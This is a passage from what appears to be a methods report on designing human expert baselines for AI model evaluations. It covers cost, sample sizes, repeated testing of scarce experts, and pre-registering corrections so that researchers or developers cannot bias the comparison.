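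Recent official guidance focuses mainly on how to test the AI models, not the humans they are compared with. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, both cover automated tests of AI models. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a newer reporting scheme, has a checklist that includes piloting the evaluation and calibrating baselines. Kaur and colleagues offer a template for recording which pay incentives researchers chose and why.

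### Objections to the design

Cost is the most obvious objection. At $200 an hour, 60 chemists working for six hours would cost $72,000 before bonuses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point lead, a study would need about 125 people in the condition the claim describes, which would cost $150,000. STREAM accepts cost as a reason to omit a human baseline if the developer explains it and offers another comparison.

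Most studies don't need the full design. An ordinary baseline is enough when one side is far ahead, so the full design is worth the expense only when the lead is small and an important decision depends on it. The researchers could also test people only under the condition the claim describes. Testing thirty rested, well-paid chemists would compare the AI directly with chemists at their best, without estimating *f* or *e*.

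Some fields may not have 60 willing experts. The experiments Paskov and colleagues discussed had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. When experts are scarce, researchers can test each person twice on different questions, once with a bonus and once without, in random order. If people's two scores have a correlation of 0.8, testing 30 experts twice would take the same total hours as testing 60 once, but would estimate *e* with a standard error of 0.9 points instead of 2.1. However, the first test can affect the second, as it seemed to in Esterman's experiment with photographs, and people who have just had a bonus may resent losing it.

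The rested condition suits claims about what chemists can do at their best, but it is a poor basis for claims about ordinary work, because few chemists are paid to work two hours a day in perfect quiet. The ordinary condition only partly solves this problem, since people still know they are taking a test. Records from real work, like those from breast screening, are better when researchers can establish the right answers.

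Researchers may choose corrections that favour people, and this is the most serious threat to the credibility of such studies. Both corrections in the example raised the human score. A researcher who wants people to win can keep looking for reasons they underperformed, such as a noisy room or a bad night's sleep, without looking as hard for poor prompts or tight computing limits that held the model back.

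A developer can benefit from a low human baseline if it advertises its model as better than experts, or from a high one if beating experts would trigger costly safety measures. The researchers should therefore publish the corrections they plan to make, including any that could favour the model, before they see any scores. They should also report *G* alongside *G*\*.
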